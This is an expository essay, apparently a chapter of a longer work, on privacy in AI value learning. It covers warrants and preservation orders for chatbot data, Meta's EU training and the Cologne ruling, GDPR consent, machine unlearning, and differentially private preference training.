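Investigators can request one person's conversations with a chatbot from the company that runs it. The main American law on this is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which Congress wrote with early email and data storage in mind. Investigators normally get a warrant for the contents of messages, especially since a federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that the Fourth Amendment protects email. To get one, they have to convince a judge that the messages will probably contain evidence of a crime. They need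 only a subpoena for basic details, such as a customer's name and payment method, and they can often issue one without asking a judge.

It is less settled how far these rules cover chatbots, because the user is talking to the company's own product instead of sending a message to another person. The law gives special protection to what people tell their doctors and lawyers, but it generally doesn't extend that protection to the same things typed into a chatbot.

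A warrant is much better than no safeguard, because it requires grounds for suspicion and the approval of a judge who is independent of the investigators. But a judge can also forbid the company to tell the user about the warrant, so Ruth might be able to read everything in her profile without learning that the police had read it too.

### Orders to keep chats

A court can also make a company keep data it would otherwise have deleted. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, users' chats might have contained evidence of ChatGPT reproducing the newspaper's articles. In May 2025, a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT's output logs, including those from chats that users had deleted. OpenAI could stop saving new logs that September, but it still had to keep those it had already saved. The court later ordered it to give the newspaper's side a sample of 20 million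 chats with identifying details removed.

The legal basis is ordinary. In American lawsuits, both sides must keep evidence that may be relevant, and a judge can order them to do so. This makes sense for a company's own emails, but here it affected an enormous number of people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit and had been told that deleted chats would normally disappear within 30 days. Lermen and colleagues' experiments with redacted interviews showed that removing names protects people less than it seems to.

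The newspaper wanted the chats only for its lawsuit, but a preservation order in that lawsuit could also affect what the government can get. If the police get a warrant for Ruth's chats after she has deleted them, the company may still have copies because of the order, even though she isn't a party to the lawsuit.

### When the record describes someone's values

Governments have even more reason to demand a value profile than purchase records or chats. Investigators with a list of Ruth's purchases have to guess what she believes. Location data can help them guess, since it can suggest her politics or show that she visited a lawyer. A value profile already contains inferences about her beliefs. An official might also use it to predict how she would respond to a new law or an order she thought was wrong, even if she had never discussed either.

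A state that wanted to suppress dissent could use profiles of people's values to find likely dissenters before they had done anything. It would also harm people whose profiles were wrong. Suppose Ruth asks her assistant about a protest because her son is writing an essay on it, and the assistant records that she supports the protesters. It would be much harder for her to prove that she doesn't hold that belief than to explain a purchase, since for a purchase she could produce a receipt or say whom it was for.

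Her agreement with the manufacturer can't prevent any of this. Even if the company keeps a promise not to sell her profile, that promise doesn't bind a government with a valid legal demand. Hibbard's consent contract has the same gap, and his system would be an especially attractive target because it would hold models of everyone in one place.

Government access to profiles could also make value learning less accurate. People with unpopular opinions have a reason to keep quiet or give safer answers if they think officials may read their profiles. The system would then learn the values people are willing to show the state, and it would serve dissenters worst.

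Police may sometimes be justified in seeing a person's value profile. Courts have long allowed them to seize diaries and letters in serious cases, and a profile could be evidence of a planned attack. A warrant for one suspect's profile is also much less worrying than an AI system that reads everyone's.

### What can limit access

The law could require a warrant for data that the government buys as well as data that it demands. This would do the most to limit bulk analysis in the United States, because a judge would need a reason to approve each search. The government could still legally obtain the profiles of individual suspects. Internal rules are easier to introduce than a law, but they are also easier to remove. For example, the Director of National Intelligence issued rules for sensitive commercial data in 2024, and a later director can change them without a vote in Congress.

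Companies can refuse to let governments use their AI systems for such analysis. After the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, Wyden asked Amodei and the heads of three rival companies whether they prohibit it. Refusals would make the practice harder and draw public attention to it, but Anthropic's experience shows that the government can punish a company that refuses and can find another supplier. The Decoder also cites Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, who thinks AI companies keep their policies on military use vague so they can change course.

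The most dependable protection is not to hold the data, since a company can't hand over a profile it doesn't have. The preservation order against OpenAI, for example, didn't affect business customers whose agreements barred the company from storing any of their data, because there was nothing to preserve. Ordinary users could protect themselves only by deleting their chats, and the order required OpenAI to keep the deleted chats.

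Keeping the profile on Ruth's own device would give her similar protection if the manufacturer kept no copy. With a warrant, the police could still seize the device and try to unlock it. But they would have to do this household by household, so profiling the whole population would again take a lot of time and money. Some methods also let a company learn what its users have in common without collecting their raw data.

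## Meta's AI training in Europe and the legal test of consent

European law often allows companies to use people's data without asking them. On 27 May 2025, Meta began training its Llama language models on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults in the European Union, leaving out only people who had objected. Consumer groups tried to stop this and lost in court. The same rules would apply to a company that wanted to learn people's values from their data, and to anyone who offered Hibbard's consent contract in Europe.

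### Posts, notifications and an objection form

Meta explained in *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) that it would train on posts, comments and people's conversations with its AI assistant so that its models could learn dialects, local knowledge and how different countries use humour. Users received a notification with a link to an objection form. Meta excluded public data from the accounts of under-18s, and it excluded private messages unless someone in the chat shared them with its AI features. The person sharing a message may not have written it. In *AI hot mess*, the legal scholar Pesch (2025) gives the example of someone who has Meta's AI transcribe a friend's voice message without the friend knowing.

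Meta originally planned to start the training in June 2024. The privacy group noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, complained to regulators in 11 countries, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission, Meta's lead privacy regulator in the EU, asked the company to wait. According to RTÉ, Meta then updated its notices, made the objection form easier to use, gave people more time and told them how to make old posts private. The Irish regulator said in its *DPC statement on Meta AI* that Meta had to report by October 2025 on how well the safeguards worked. The regulator did not prohibit the training, but this does not mean it found the training lawful.

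Other regulators were more sceptical. Euronews (2025) reports that those in Belgium, the Netherlands and Hamburg had warned users in April. Malta's regulator, the IDPC, doubted in *Meta to Use Facebook and Instagram Personal Data for AI Training* that AI training was compatible with people's original reasons for sharing their posts.

### Legitimate interest instead of consent

Under Article 6 of the GDPR, a company needs one of six legal grounds to use personal data. One is consent. Another is legitimate interest, which doesn't require anyone's agreement. noyb gives the example of a bank's security cameras. A thief wouldn't consent to being filmed, but the bank has a good reason to film him.

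Meta relied on legitimate interest, so it could use people's posts for training unless they objected, which Article 21 gives them the right to do. If it had relied on consent, it could not have used the posts of users who ignored the notification. Legally, the opt-out was a substitute for consent, so the conditions in Article 7, such as making consent as easy to withdraw as to give, did not apply.

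Instead, the company's plan has to pass a three-part test. Meta must have a legitimate interest, it must need the data to pursue that interest, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh Meta's interest.

In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, gave an opinion on how this test applies to AI models. It accepted that developers can in principle rely on legitimate interest, but said regulators must examine each case, including whether people could reasonably expect the use given where they posted the data and their privacy settings. The Board also said a trained model counts as anonymous only if the chance of getting personal data out of it is insignificant. If a developer trained a model unlawfully, a regulator may be able to order its deletion.

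Meta claims the European Data Protection Board's opinion "affirmed that our original approach met our legal obligations". This overstates the opinion, which set out general criteria and did not judge Meta's plan.

noyb argues that Meta fails the test. It points out that the EU's Court of Justice had already ruled that Meta couldn't use legitimate interest to justify targeted advertising. It also thinks Meta doesn't need everyone's data. If 10% of users opted in, it says, Meta would have more than enough to learn European languages. With the roughly 400 million European users that noyb counts, this would be 40 million people.

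This is plausible for the larger languages, but less so for values, because people who opt in may differ from those who don't. Suppose a fifth of users care strongly about privacy, and only 2% of them agree to the training, compared with 12% of everyone else. Then 10% of all users agree, but people who care strongly about privacy make up 4% of those who agree instead of 20%. A model trained on their posts could badly underestimate how much Europeans care about privacy. An opt-out creates the same kind of bias, though a smaller one if few people object.

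### The Cologne ruling

The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an emergency order to stop Meta from training AI on posts. The court refused on 23 May 2025, after a preliminary review.

The court found that Meta had a legitimate interest in building an assistant adapted to regional habits, since legitimate interests can be commercial. Meta also had to show that no less intrusive method would work equally well, but in an emergency case it only had to show that this was more likely than not. The association suggested that Meta could use anonymised data, synthetic (computer-generated) data, or only people's conversations with its assistant, but the court saw no sufficiently reliable alternative.

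Weighing Meta's interests against those of users was harder. The judges decided that users could expect Meta to train AI on their posts only from 26 June 2024, the start date Meta first announced. Before then, many users had never heard of training an AI system. Hamburg's data protection commissioner, who gave evidence, preferred 27 May 2025. But the court allowed Meta to use older posts too, because users could object or make them private. It also noted that the posts were already public and search engines could find them, so training was unlikely to cause new harm by disclosing them.

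The opt-out doesn't protect third parties. If Ruth's sister writes about her in a public post, only the sister can keep that post out of the training data. Schools, nurseries and companies can't object on behalf of their accounts, although these may contain pictures of children. The judges acknowledged both problems but still ruled for Meta, mainly because they thought the model was unlikely to reproduce a fact that appears only once in a huge dataset. They also gave weight to the EU's declared aim of becoming a world leader in trustworthy AI.

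That reasoning wouldn't help a company that builds value profiles. Verbraucherzentrale NRW had also argued that Meta was breaking the EU's Digital Markets Act by combining data from Facebook and Instagram. The court disagreed because Meta was putting partly de-identified fragments into one training set, without linking each person's data across the two platforms. An assistant that learns Ruth's values has to link her data, and it is supposed to remember facts about her that appear only once.

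### Sensitive facts that nobody stated

Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection to data that reveals someone's health, ethnicity, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. Using such data is illegal unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions.

The EU's Court of Justice interprets "reveals" broadly. In a 2022 case, Lithuanian officials had to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published some of the declarations online, which could include the name of a spouse or partner. The court treated the name as sensitive, even though it isn't sensitive in itself, because it may allow readers to infer the official's sexual orientation. In 2024 the court took the same approach to orders of medicines from an online pharmacy, even if the customer might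 be buying for someone else.

Two further points from a 2023 case about Meta are especially important for value learning. First, the prohibition on processing sensitive information applies even if the company doesn't want the information or the information is wrong. An entry wrongly saying that Ruth has depression, based on her question about a friend's antidepressant, would still be health data. Second, if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the prohibition applies to the whole set.

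The Cologne judges accepted that Meta's training data would contain sensitive facts. They thought Meta could use what people had posted about themselves, since Article 9 makes an exception for data that someone has "manifestly made public". The exception doesn't cover Ruth's illness if her sister posted about it. In a case like that, the court held that Article 9's prohibition takes effect only once Ruth asks for the data to be removed. It borrowed this rule from a case about search engines.

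This is the weakest part of the ruling. Ruth can't ask Meta to remove a post she has never seen. A search engine can also stop showing a link, whereas the court recognised that removing something from a trained model is difficult. The court's main reason was that a literal reading of Article 9 would make it impossible to train generative AI on large datasets in Europe. That may be true, but it is as much an argument for changing the law as for reading it differently. The judges said that a court hearing the full case would have to consider asking the Court of Justice about this.

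The same rules would apply much more directly to a value profile. A list of what Ruth believes is right, what she fears and which political causes she supports would almost certainly reveal her political opinions or philosophical beliefs. The company would be collecting these on purpose, and most would never have been public. In practice, the company would need her explicit consent, so an opt-out like Meta's wouldn't be enough. Hibbard was therefore right to make consent central to his design, but his system would also observe third parties who had not consented.

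### Later developments

Pesch criticises how the court reached its decision. The court relied heavily on a short statement from the Irish regulator, which arrived the night before the hearing and cited no provision of the GDPR. It also relied on informal statements by a Meta manager. According to two people who attended, the judges reversed the views they had expressed at the hearing, and Hamburg's commissioner announced there that he would try to stop Meta in Germany. One of the two worked for the plaintiff's side, but Pesch says the other was independent and gave a consistent account. The official minutes cover the six-hour hearing in only three pages, so they don't settle the matter.

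After the ruling, the commissioner dropped his plan in favour of a consistent European position. In August 2025, a court in Schleswig-Holstein dismissed a second emergency application, from a Dutch foundation, because it wasn't urgent enough. heise's *Urgent decision* explains that the Cologne ruling is final in the emergency proceedings, but that the parties can still bring a full case. Ireland's Data Protection Commission hasn't treated such training as generally acceptable. In spring 2025 it opened an inquiry into X, formerly Twitter, for training generative AI on Europeans' data, according to its *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026).

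The European Commission wants to settle some of these questions by changing the GDPR. In November 2025 it proposed a new article confirming that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and run AI systems, as long as people have an unconditional right to object. It also proposed an exception to Article 9 for sensitive data that remains in a training set even though the developer tried to avoid it. The developer would have to remove such data when they found it, or keep it out of the system's outputs if removing it took disproportionate effort. The result would be similar to that of the Cologne ruling, but on a firmer legal basis.

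These changes are still a proposal, which the European Parliament and the member states would have to adopt. They are separate from the AI Act amendments in force since July 2026, which mainly postpone duties for high-risk AI systems and don't change the GDPR's rules on consent or legitimate interest.

### Whether refusal is free

Under the GDPR's introductory notes, consent isn't free if someone can't refuse "without detriment". So it matters for Hibbard's contract whether losing your say is a detriment or just the absence of a benefit.

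Philosophers often distinguish threats from offers by asking whether refusing leaves someone worse off than they would otherwise have been. Someone who declines ChatGPT's memory gets less personalized answers, but is no worse off than before the feature existed. Hibbard's system, however, would make decisions that affect everyone. If it ignored the wishes of people who refused, it could leave them worse off than if nobody had built it. This happened to C in the three-person example, so for C the contract is more like a threat.

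An AI system that learns values from personal data can count people's values only if they give up some privacy. Voting takes about an hour, and the secret ballot keeps each person's choice private. So it would be unfair to defend ignoring people who opt out by saying that democracies also ignore people who don't vote.

The Court of Justice faced a milder version of this problem in its 2023 ruling on Meta. It said users must be able to refuse particular uses of their data without giving up the service entirely, and that a company could offer an equivalent version, if necessary for an appropriate fee. Meta then gave Europeans a choice between accepting personalised ads and paying for a subscription. In April 2025, the European Commission decided that this arrangement broke the Digital Markets Act because it didn't offer a less personalised but equivalent service.

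An equivalent version of Hibbard's contract would need to count people without modelling them in detail. For example, the system could ask them to fill in a short questionnaire, since in a small study by Yun and colleagues, a questionnaire captured most of what weeks of chat revealed. If people refused even that, the system could assign them the average of everyone else's ratings. Both methods would serve C less accurately than a full model, but C would still count. It seems fair to ask people to accept a moderate loss of accuracy in exchange for privacy, but not to give up all influence over a system that runs much of the world.

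### Consent to unknown inferences

Specific consent is difficult when neither side knows what the system will infer. The assistant could ask Ruth before each new kind of inference, but a question such as "may I work out whether you're pregnant?" already suggests that the assistant has a reason to ask.

She could instead set permissions by subject in advance, allowing food but forbidding religion. But a grocery list can reveal that someone keeps kosher or fasts during Ramadan. An assistant that followed her rule strictly couldn't look at her shopping, and one that ignored clues about religion might order pork for a Muslim household.

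Limiting what the assistant does with its knowledge works better. Ruth could agree that it may use whatever it learns only to run the heating and order groceries. She can understand this limit without predicting what the assistant will infer, and she could tell a regulator if a health insurer seemed to know about her diet. The limit also fits the GDPR's requirement that companies collect data for specified purposes. But the Cologne ruling shows how easily it can weaken, since Meta could train on posts that people wrote years before they could have expected this use.

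This solution doesn't work for Hibbard's design. Its purpose is to predict how each person would rate any possible future, so almost every fact about them is relevant to that purpose and almost every use is permitted by it. People could agree to this as they agree to give someone power of attorney over all their affairs. Such an agreement can be valid, but courts and legislators usually impose duties and supervision because the person agreeing can't know what they are approving.

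### Withdrawal after training

Meta lets people object at any time, but an objection only affects training that hasn't happened yet. The IDPC told users to object before the end of May 2025 if they wanted to keep their existing posts out of the training. At the Cologne hearing, Meta said it would not use deleted data in future training, and the court accepted that this data would gradually fade from later models.

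Personal data used in training will remain in copies of the current model that other people have already downloaded. noyb points out that Meta offers Llama free for anyone to use, so it can hardly recall a model.

The only sure way to remove Ruth's data from a model is to retrain it without her data. Retraining a large language model each time someone changes their mind is far too expensive. Researchers in "machine unlearning" look for cheaper ways to get the same or nearly the same result.

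One method, which Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues published in 2021, prepares for withdrawals before training starts. The developer splits the data into, say, 100 parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines their answers. If all of Ruth's data is in one part, the developer only has to retrain that part's model, at about 1% of the full cost. The saving shrinks when many people leave at once. If k people withdraw and their data is spread randomly, the expected number of models to retrain is

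100 × (1 − 0.99^k)

which is 63 for 100 people and 99 for 500. Each model also learns from much less data, which usually makes it worse.

Other methods change a finished model. For example, the developer can train it further to make it worse at predicting Ruth's posts while keeping it good at predicting everyone else's. This takes little computation, but the information may only be hidden. In the 2024 study *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues compressed models after unlearning by storing each number less precisely, which people routinely do to run models on smaller computers. For unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's general abilities, models retained an average of 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge before compression and 83% after it.

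A model can also produce false information about someone. Pesch considers this more worrying than reproducing true information, and notes that the two are hard to tell apart without full access to the training data. Removing Ruth's posts wouldn't necessarily stop a model from producing false claims about her. Pesch suggests that courts and regulators should demand evidence about such risks, which companies could gather by first training and testing models purely for research.

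A designer can avoid most of these difficulties by keeping personal data out of the model's weights. An assistant could keep Ruth's value profile in a separate file, much as Park and colleagues did with each person's transcript. This would be harder with Hibbard's observing system, because it searches for one program that explains everybody's behaviour together. To remove Ruth properly, it would have to repeat the search without her, and the record would still contain what her friends said about her.

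### Why individual consent isn't enough

The legal scholar Daniel Solove argued in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013) that even an ideal consent form would leave people with too many decisions to make. Some of the problems he describes are psychological. People don't read privacy notices, don't understand them if they do, and judge distant risks badly. He thinks the structural problems are worse, because they would remain even if everyone were perfectly informed and rational.

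One problem is scale. Ruth might manage her privacy well with one company, but not with the hundreds that hold data about her. Another problem is that harm often comes from combining pieces of data. If she shares her grocery list now and her location log years later, she can't weigh this risk in either decision, because it depends on the other decision and on methods that nobody has invented yet.

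Solove wants to keep consent, because laws that forbid uses of data would stop people from making choices they might have good reasons for. In later work, he proposes treating most consent to data use as "murky", meaning that it gives a company limited permission and the company must still act loyally and avoid unreasonable risks. This approach suits value learning well, because many people would want an assistant that knows them, even though they can't foresee everything it will learn.

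Data that some people agree to share can also expose others like them, as with Kogan's Facebook quiz. Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum call this the "tyranny of the minority" in *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent* (2014). One of their examples is the American retailer Target, which used purchases by women who had told it they were pregnant to find patterns that predicted pregnancy in customers who had shared only what they bought.

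Ruth's refusal barely changes the rule Target would apply to her. If 10,000 other people have agreed to share their data, adding or removing hers changes the share of people with any given trait by at most about 0.01 percentage points. The same problem affects noyb's proposal. An opt-in would keep the posts of people who refused out of Meta's training data, which is a real benefit, but the model would still learn a great deal about everyone else from the posts of 40 million volunteers.

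Refusal still has a point, because a company needs some information about Ruth to make a prediction about her, and the prediction will often be wrong if she is unusual. But the objection shows that a consent contract can't be a purely private bargain, because every person who signs it affects people who don't.

### Defaults, loyalty and bargaining together

Some rules protect people without requiring them to do anything. The GDPR requires companies to build products that, by default, use only the data they need for each purpose. Legislators can also ban particular inferences. The EU's AI Act prohibits systems that infer people's emotions at work or in school, except for medical or safety reasons, and employers can't avoid the ban by getting staff to consent. Bans address Barocas and Nissenbaum's problem directly because they cover everyone the inference could apply to. Their weakness is that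 they also block the inference for people who want it. A ban on inferring health from shopping would protect Ruth from insurers but also stop her assistant from noticing a dangerous combination of medicines.

A duty of loyalty is more flexible. Jack Balkin, an American law professor, argues that companies that hold intimate data should have obligations like those of doctors and lawyers, who can't use what they learn against their clients. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog developed a similar proposal in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021). If Ruth's assistant knows that she is afraid of losing her house, its maker could use this to warn her about an unaffordable loan, but not to sell her one. She wouldn't have to predict what the assistant would infer about her, because the duty would apply to every inference.

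Lina Khan and David Pozen criticised Balkin's idea in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Company directors already owe duties to shareholders, and a business that earns its money from targeted advertising profits from the behaviour that loyalty would restrict. Courts might then interpret loyalty so weakly that little changed. This is a serious objection to imposing the duty on an advertising company, but a weaker one for a business that its users pay. Loyalty to the customer also doesn't protect third parties, and Ruth's interests may conflict with her son's.

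People could also bargain as a group. A company loses little if one person refuses its terms, but it would have to listen to an organisation that represented a million people. Sylvie Delacroix and Neil Lawrence proposed such organisations in *Bottom-up Data Trusts* (2019). Members would hand control of their data rights to a trustee with a legal duty to act in their interest. Trusts could have different policies, so Ruth might join one that allows medical research but refuses advertising. The trustee would read the contracts, check whether companies complied and threaten to withdraw all its members' data if they didn't. This would solve much of Solove's problem of scale.

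Collective lawsuits already provide some of this power. Few people would sue Meta over €500, but noyb calculates that €500 in damages for each of 400 million users would total €200 billion. Meta would owe damages only if a court found that it broke the law, and after the Cologne ruling that looks less likely than noyb suggested.

For value learning, a trust could negotiate terms an individual can't, such as expiry dates for profiles, a right for people who refuse profiling to have their wishes counted, and a ban on selling access to governments. People with unusual needs would benefit most, since together they could insist that a system consult them. The trust should hold its members' rights but leave the profiles on members' devices, since a government could demand access to a central store. It would also need enough members to have bargaining power. If the trust refused a company's terms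 but millions of other people accepted them, the company could still use those people's data to learn to predict the trust's members.

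## Learning shared preferences under differential privacy

A company that only wants to learn the values people share doesn't need to know what any one person thinks. It can use differential privacy, which adds a measured amount of random noise so that the results barely depend on any one person's data.

### A survey that nobody has to answer honestly

The statistician Stanley Warner published the simplest method, randomised response, in 1965. Suppose a survey asks 10,000 people whether it is ever right to break the law for a good cause. Each person secretly tosses two coins. Anyone who gets two heads gives the opposite of their true answer, and everyone else tells the truth. So each answer is truthful with probability 3/4.

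If 60% of people hold the view, the share who say yes will be about

0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.55

Since a quarter of the people who disagree also say yes, researchers can correct for the noise by calculating (0.55 − 0.25) / 0.5, which gives 60% again. The standard error is about one percentage point. It would have been half a point with honest answers from the same people, so the noise reduces accuracy about as much as losing three-quarters of the sample would.

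Suppose Ruth says yes. People who hold the view say yes 75% of the time and people who don't say it 25% of the time, so her answer multiplies the odds that she holds it by 3. Someone who thought there was a 60% chance that she held it should raise that to 82%. If she had said no, they should have lowered it to 33%. A thief or a new owner of the company can't learn any more than this from her answer, because nobody recorded her true answer.

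In 2006, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues turned this idea into a general definition. A procedure M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and any set of possible results O,

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O]

The coin-toss survey has ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, because e^(ln 3) = 3. A smaller ε means stronger protection, and at ε = 0 the results would reveal nothing about anyone. Many methods also add a tiny number δ, such as 0.00001, to the right-hand side, which roughly allows for a small chance that the guarantee fails.

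The definition limits what people can learn from Ruth's participation, but they can still learn about her from other people's answers. If the survey finds that 95% of nurses in her town would go on strike, her employer will guess that she would too, whether or not she took part. Differential privacy therefore doesn't solve the problem Barocas and Nissenbaum describe, in which volunteers reveal facts about everyone else.

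### A hundred questions

The factor of 3 applies to one answer. If Ruth answers 100 questions with new coin tosses each time, the factors multiply and the ε values add up to 100 × ln 3, or about 110. Her answers could then shift the odds by a factor of up to 3^100, a 48-digit number, so the guarantee is practically worthless.

This matters in practice when the questions are related. Suppose a religious person would truthfully answer yes to all 100 questions and anyone else would answer no. If Ruth is religious, about 75 of her noisy answers will be yes, which leaves no real doubt that she is. Unrelated questions can identify her too. Someone who knows her opinions would find that they match about 75 of the answers in her record. The opinions of a stranger who agrees with her on half the questions would match about 50, with less than a one-in-a-million chance of matching 75 or more.

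To keep the total at ln 3, the survey has to spread the protection over all the questions. With 10,000 people, it has at least three ways to do this:

| Method | Standard error for each question |
|---|---|
| Everyone answers all 100 questions, truthfully 50.3% of the time | 91 points |
| Everyone answers one question chosen at random, truthfully 75% of the time | 10 points |
| Everyone answers all 100 truthfully, and the company adds noise to the totals before using them | 1.4 points |

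The first method is useless. The second would again have an error of one point if a million people took part, so it is much better to ask many people one question each than to ask a few people everything. The third is accurate because the noise only has to hide one person's effect on each total, but it requires the company to hold everyone's true answers, which a thief could steal or a court could demand. A company that promises differential privacy should therefore say where it adds the noise as well as how much.

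### Training a model on the World Values Survey

Qi, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, applied these ideas to the World Values Survey, which has asked people in more than 120 societies about religion, politics, gender and other subjects. They took 94 of its questions, had a language model reword each one 20 times, and trained other models to predict the median answer. They compared three methods:

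- Randomised response keeps the median answer with probability e^ε / (e^ε + K − 1), where K is the number of possible answers, and otherwise replaces it with one of the others at random.
- The exponential mechanism draws an answer at random instead of using the median. The probability of each answer is proportional to e^(εn/2), where n is how many people gave it, so popular answers are much more likely.
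- DP-SGD leaves the answers alone and adds noise during training. It limits how much any one example can change the model, then adds random noise to the combined change.

The table gives each method's lowest error with Qwen3.5-9B, one of the models, as a fraction of the length of the answer scale.

| Method | Average error | ε |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 0.092 | (none) |
| Randomised response | 0.089 | 16 |
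| Exponential mechanism | 0.129 | 32 |
| DP-SGD | 0.145 | 513 |

On a scale from 1 to 10, an error of 0.092 is about 0.8 points and an error of 0.145 is about 1.3. Randomised response did not increase the error, but its ε of 16 allows the odds to shift by a factor of almost 9 million. With four possible answers, the chance of replacing a given answer is about 1 in 3 million. There were only 1,500 training examples, so the method almost certainly changed none of them, and its slightly lower error is probably due to chance. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that such large values of ε offer little practical protection.

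Their second test is more informative about how much privacy reduces the benefit of training. It used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey answers from different countries, and measured the share of a model's predicted answers that would have to change to match the real ones. This share was 37.2% before training and 18.2% after training without privacy. With randomised response, it was 18.9% at ε = 5 and 29.3% at ε = 1. So at ε = 1, where protection is close to that of the coin-toss survey, training kept about 42% of its benefit. At ε = 5 it kept 96%, but the odds could shift by a factor of 148.

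These values of ε apply to each training answer, not to each person. In the World Values Survey test, someone who answered all 75 training questions would have a total ε of at least 75 when each answer had an ε of 1. An ε that large guarantees almost no privacy, but the real risk to that person is much lower than it suggests, because one person rarely changes the median of a large group.

Qi and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a model trained without noise could often tell which region a set of answers came from. Noise that protects individuals isn't meant to prevent this. A model that has learned a region's values well will reveal them, so a government could still use the model to find out which regions opposed it.

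### Detecting whose comparisons a company used

Chatbot developers more often train on people's choices between two responses. These choices can be sensitive too, for example when both responses are about abortion. Sayak Ray Chowdhury and colleagues applied randomised response to such choices in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (2023). Their method randomly flips some choices and corrects the training formula for the expected number of flips, much as subtracting 0.25 and dividing by 0.5 corrects the survey result. Other researchers that year used DP-SGD at every stage of training instead.

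Without such noise, an attacker may be able to tell whether a developer trained on a particular comparison. In *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024) built an attack that measures how much more likely the trained model is than a reference model to produce each response. If training has made the preferred response unusually likely, the developer probably used that comparison.

They found that models were more vulnerable after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chatbot on the comparisons themselves, than when the developer first trained a reward model on the comparisons. The reward model lowers the risk because the chatbot never learns from the comparisons directly.

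The attacker must already have a copy of the comparison, so the attack confirms a suspicion rather than uncovering something new. That can still do harm. If a company trained a model on conversations with patients of an addiction clinic, confirming that Ruth's conversation was among them would reveal that she was a patient.

### What private training costs now

A single choice can now be protected with little noise. In DPO, each comparison pushes the model towards the preferred response with a strength ψ between 0 and 1. If the person had chosen the other response, the push would have been along the same line in the opposite direction, with strength 1 − ψ. PrivDPO, which Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, therefore needs to add noise only along that line, whereas DP-SGD adds it to every number that training can change.

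At ε = ln 3, PrivDPO replaces ψ with ψ + 0.5 three-quarters of the time and with ψ − 1.5 otherwise. If ψ is 0.4, the model gets either a push of 0.9 towards the response Ruth preferred or a push of 1.1 away from it. The average is 0.75 × 0.9 − 0.25 × 1.1 = 0.4, which is the correct push. If she had preferred the other response, the model would have got one of the same two pushes, but with the probabilities swapped, so observing the push changes the odds that she preferred a given response by a factor of 3.

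Jiang and colleagues tested this on a public Anthropic dataset of 161,000 comparisons. At ε = 1, a model with 3 billion parameters learned to match people's preferences 63.6% of the time, compared with 64.8% without privacy and 60.3% with ordinary randomised response. Guessing would give 50%. The loss of 1.2 points is about as large as the variation between training runs. Two other models lost 1.3 and 2.7 points.

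However, PrivDPO protects only the choice and treats the conversation as public. This is reasonable when a company pays people to judge responses to public questions, but not when the conversation is Ruth's own. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) gives the example of a 35-year-old software engineer in the Bay Area who asks about treatment for early-onset Parkinson's disease. The question reveals much more about the engineer than their preferred answer does.

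Their method protects the whole record. It adds noise only while training a small reward model, then uses that model to pick the best of several responses from a public chatbot. Picking responses doesn't use the private data again, so it doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee. On the same Anthropic dataset, the reward model scored the preferred response higher 59.4% of the time at ε = 1, compared with 52% to 53% for the rival methods they tested. Relaxing ε from 0.5 to 2 raised accuracy by less than one point, so the reward model's simplicity probably limits accuracy more than the noise does.

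Neither result protects a person who contributes many comparisons. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, studied this case with 1,800 simulated users who each provided 50 comparisons of summaries. Under randomised response, a total ε of 3 split across 50 choices leaves 0.06 for each, so each choice is reported truthfully only 51.5% of the time. Their own method first averages, for each user, the model changes computed from that user's choices. These averages tend to be similar across users, so hiding any one of them takes less noise.

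Even so, at ε = 3, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's only 39% of the time, so training had made the summaries worse. At ε = 8 this rose to 63%, but an ε of 8 allows the odds to shift by a factor of about 3,000. So a company can now hide one choice with little loss in model quality, but hiding everything a regular user has told it still reduces quality a lot.

### Why noise can't serve one person

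The noise added for privacy reduces accuracy less as the group grows. In Cho and Sun's analysis, the ordinary error from limited data shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of records, while the extra error from privacy shrinks in proportion to 1/(n²ε²). With ε fixed, doubling the data halves the ordinary error and cuts the extra error to a quarter.

Ruth's own assistant can't benefit from this, because it has to learn one person's values. Differential privacy would require it to behave almost the same way if she held the opposite values. At ε = ln 3, an assistant that started with even odds on whether she wanted meat or fish could order the right one at most 75% of the time. Setting ε high enough to make the assistant reliable would remove the protection.

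This is also a problem for people with unusual needs, such as C in the example from Hibbard's proposal to model everyone individually. Differential privacy requires the results to be almost the same whether or not C takes part. If nobody else shares C's need, it would therefore protect C's secret by ensuring that the need has almost no effect on what the system learns.

### Keeping the profile on the device

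For a personal assistant, the designer can instead limit who can access the profile. The most direct way is to store it on Ruth's phone or a device in her home and run the model there. The assistant can then use her true preferences, and the manufacturer never receives them.

The company can still learn from its customers with federated learning, which Google has used to improve the suggestions on its phone keyboard. The company sends everyone the same model, each device works out how its owner's data would change it, and the company combines the changes into a better model. Even when the raw data stays at home, an observer can sometimes reconstruct images and text from the changes a device sends, as Ligeng Zhu and colleagues showed in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019). The company can protect against this with cryptography that reveals only the sum of many people's changes, and by adding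 noise to that sum. Ruth's assistant could then start from shared preferences learned under differential privacy and adjust to her at home.

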